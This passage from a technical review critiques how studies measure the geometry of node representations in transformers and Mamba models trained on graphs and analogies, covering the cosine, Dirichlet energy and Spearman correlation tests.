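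PCA has the same problem. If the nodes of the sixteen-node ring have vectors of this kind, the first two principal components show a perfect ring, and their subspace overlap with the low eigenvectors is 1. The correlation between vector distances and steps around the ring is 0.59, even though all nonadjacent nodes are equally far apart, whether they are two steps apart on the ring or eight.

The paper recommends examining inner products or cosines between all pairs, including those that never appeared together in training. Dirichlet energy cannot replace this test. The local vectors have a degree-weighted score of 0.57, halfway from chance to the minimum. A perfect circle with half the total spread, plus an equal amount of variation that places all pairs equally far apart, has exactly the same score:

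| Steps apart | Cosine, local vectors | Cosine, half circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| 4 | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| 8 | −0.14 | −0.53 |

The cosines use centered vectors. Energy depends only on the first row and the total spread, so it doesn't reflect differences in the other rows.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each leaf and the first node of every path in the large path-star graphs. It was highest when the two nodes were on the same path, even in models trained only on edges, which never saw those two nodes together. The pattern was clearer in Mamba than in the transformer.

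This is good evidence that the vectors contain information beyond single edges, but it only weakly supports a spectral cause. With 10,000 equal paths, the lowest nonzero eigenvalue has 9,999 independent eigenvectors, and vectors with 384 coordinates cannot represent them all. The spectral layout also predicts that, on paths with five nodes after the root, the first node lies only 28% as far from the root as the leaf does, but cosines ignore length and so cannot test this. The direct evidence for low eigenvectors comes from the small graphs.

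The inner-product test can also miss a global structure. If a model stores all of the graph's eigenvectors at nearly equal strength, the cosines resemble the list of edges even though the smooth patterns are present. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the vectors' size lies along each eigenvector.

### When memorization produces no geometry

Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) reached a less favorable result in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* They trained eight-layer transformers to predict a node's successor on several kinds of graph, usually with sixty nodes. All the models gave a valid successor at least 99.9% of the time. The researchers then compared distances between final-layer vectors with shortest-path distances, mainly by Spearman correlation.

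Besides chains and rings, they tested random graphs in which every node has three neighbors and Watts–Strogatz graphs. A Watts–Strogatz graph starts as a ring lattice, here with each node joined to the two nearest nodes on either side, and then has some edges rewired at random. In the main test, only the Watts–Strogatz graphs had two-way edges. A separate test used two-way edges for every graph:

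| Graph | Main test | All edges two-way | Calculated from shared successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Ring | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Three neighbors per node | 0.33 | 0.50 | about 0.48 |
| Ring lattice, no rewiring | – | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Watts–Strogatz, 20% rewired | 0.63 | 0.66 | – |

The two-way results are easier to interpret. On a one-way ring, going from a node to its successor takes one step, but going back takes 59. If the calculation includes both directions of every pair, even a perfect circle has a correlation of exactly zero.

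Reddy and colleagues conclude that memorization alone does not produce geometry. They argue that geometry becomes recoverable when the graph's structure and the task make nodes less interchangeable. Their own results fit poorly with the symmetry part of this explanation. The unrewired ring lattice is fully symmetric but has a correlation of 0.56, and rewiring raises it by less than the variation between runs. The one-way chain has no symmetry, yet its correlation is close to zero. Reddy and colleagues respond that the task itself can make nodes interchangeable, and point to the number and overlap of valid successors.

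That overlap may explain most of the pattern without any global geometry. The table's last column assumes that each node's final vector is the sum of unrelated vectors for its valid successors, like neighbor averaging without the node's own vector. Two nodes are then closer if they share successors, and all other pairs are equally far apart. Neighbors on a ring share no successor, but joined nodes on the lattice share one or two of their four. The correlations computed from these local vectors are close to the measured ones for the lattice and the three-neighbor graphs, and higher than the measured ones for the chain and ring. Repeating the correlation on pairs with no shared successor would show whether any global geometry remains.

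The attention mechanism makes little difference. On Watts–Strogatz graphs, a network with only node vectors and one linear layer scored 0.55, against 0.63 for the full transformer, and no architecture did better than about 0.04 on the chain. Training on eight-node walks instead of single steps also did not change the ordering of the graphs. Increasing the width from 32 to 256 coordinates lowered the correlation for the three-neighbor graphs from 0.62 to 0.28.

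The poor result for rings still conflicts with the circles found by Noroozizadeh and colleagues, who report that small transformers form a geometry even from one-way edges. Size cannot explain the disagreement, because Reddy and colleagues also found a correlation near zero on a ring of sixteen nodes. The two groups measured different layers. Noroozizadeh and colleagues examined the input vectors of one-layer transformers, while the main results of Reddy and colleagues come from the last of eight layers, where a vector has to identify the next node. But the input vectors in Reddy and colleagues' models also scored only 0.06 on the one-way ring, so the choice of layer probably does not fully explain the disagreement. Training settings could also contribute, since they affected the result on the fifteen-node ring. Reddy and colleagues measured only fully trained models, so their results would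 not show a geometry that formed and then disappeared.

### Energy during training on analogies

Minegishi and colleagues tracked Dirichlet energy while training a one-layer transformer to learn which entities play the same role in two categories. Their graph connects only these counterparts. The raw energy falls substantially before the model becomes good at naming counterparts it has not been shown. The token that prompts the model for a counterpart also tends to attend more to the original entity before accuracy rises.

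In a run with 1,000 kinds of relation, the model learned to make these analogies and later lost the ability. Its energy rose again over the same period. This makes coincidence less likely, but growing vectors can also raise raw energy, as the paper's appendix shows for a model whose accuracy stayed stable.

The model sees most of this graph's edges in training, since holding out 10% of the ten pairs leaves only one for testing. The total energy can therefore fall because the nine trained pairs move together. Comparing the distance between the held-out counterparts with distances between other entities would be closer to the inner-product test.

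Energy also does not quite measure the mechanism that Minegishi and colleagues propose, in which the model adds the same vector f to any entity to reach its counterpart. If δ_i is the displacement between the two entities in pair i, and m is the average displacement, the energy over ten pairs is

10‖m‖² + Σ_i ‖δ_i − m‖²

Adding one vector works perfectly when the second term is zero, however large the first term is. The energy could fall just because the two categories moved closer together, without the displacements becoming more parallel. Minegishi and colleagues measure parallelism separately, using the model's output vectors for the counterparts, and find that it rises with accuracy.

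They also changed the data and the training settings. Analogies failed to emerge with only 100 kinds of relation or with 90% of the pairs held out. Accuracy fell as they removed more facts within the categories, or replaced more relations in one category with random ones. Moderate weight decay made analogies emerge earlier, while very strong weight decay prevented them, though the model could still combine two known relations.

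These experiments show that the ability depends on a shared relational structure. But none of them changes only the geometry, and for most of them the paper reports accuracy but not Dirichlet energy. In the pretrained Gemma 2 models, energy falls in the later layers as the probability of the correct counterpart rises, but this is again a correlation.

A stronger test would move one held-out entity's vector after training so that its displacement matches the others, and check whether the model outputs the right counterpart. The control would move the vector the same distance in a direction that leaves the mismatch unchanged.
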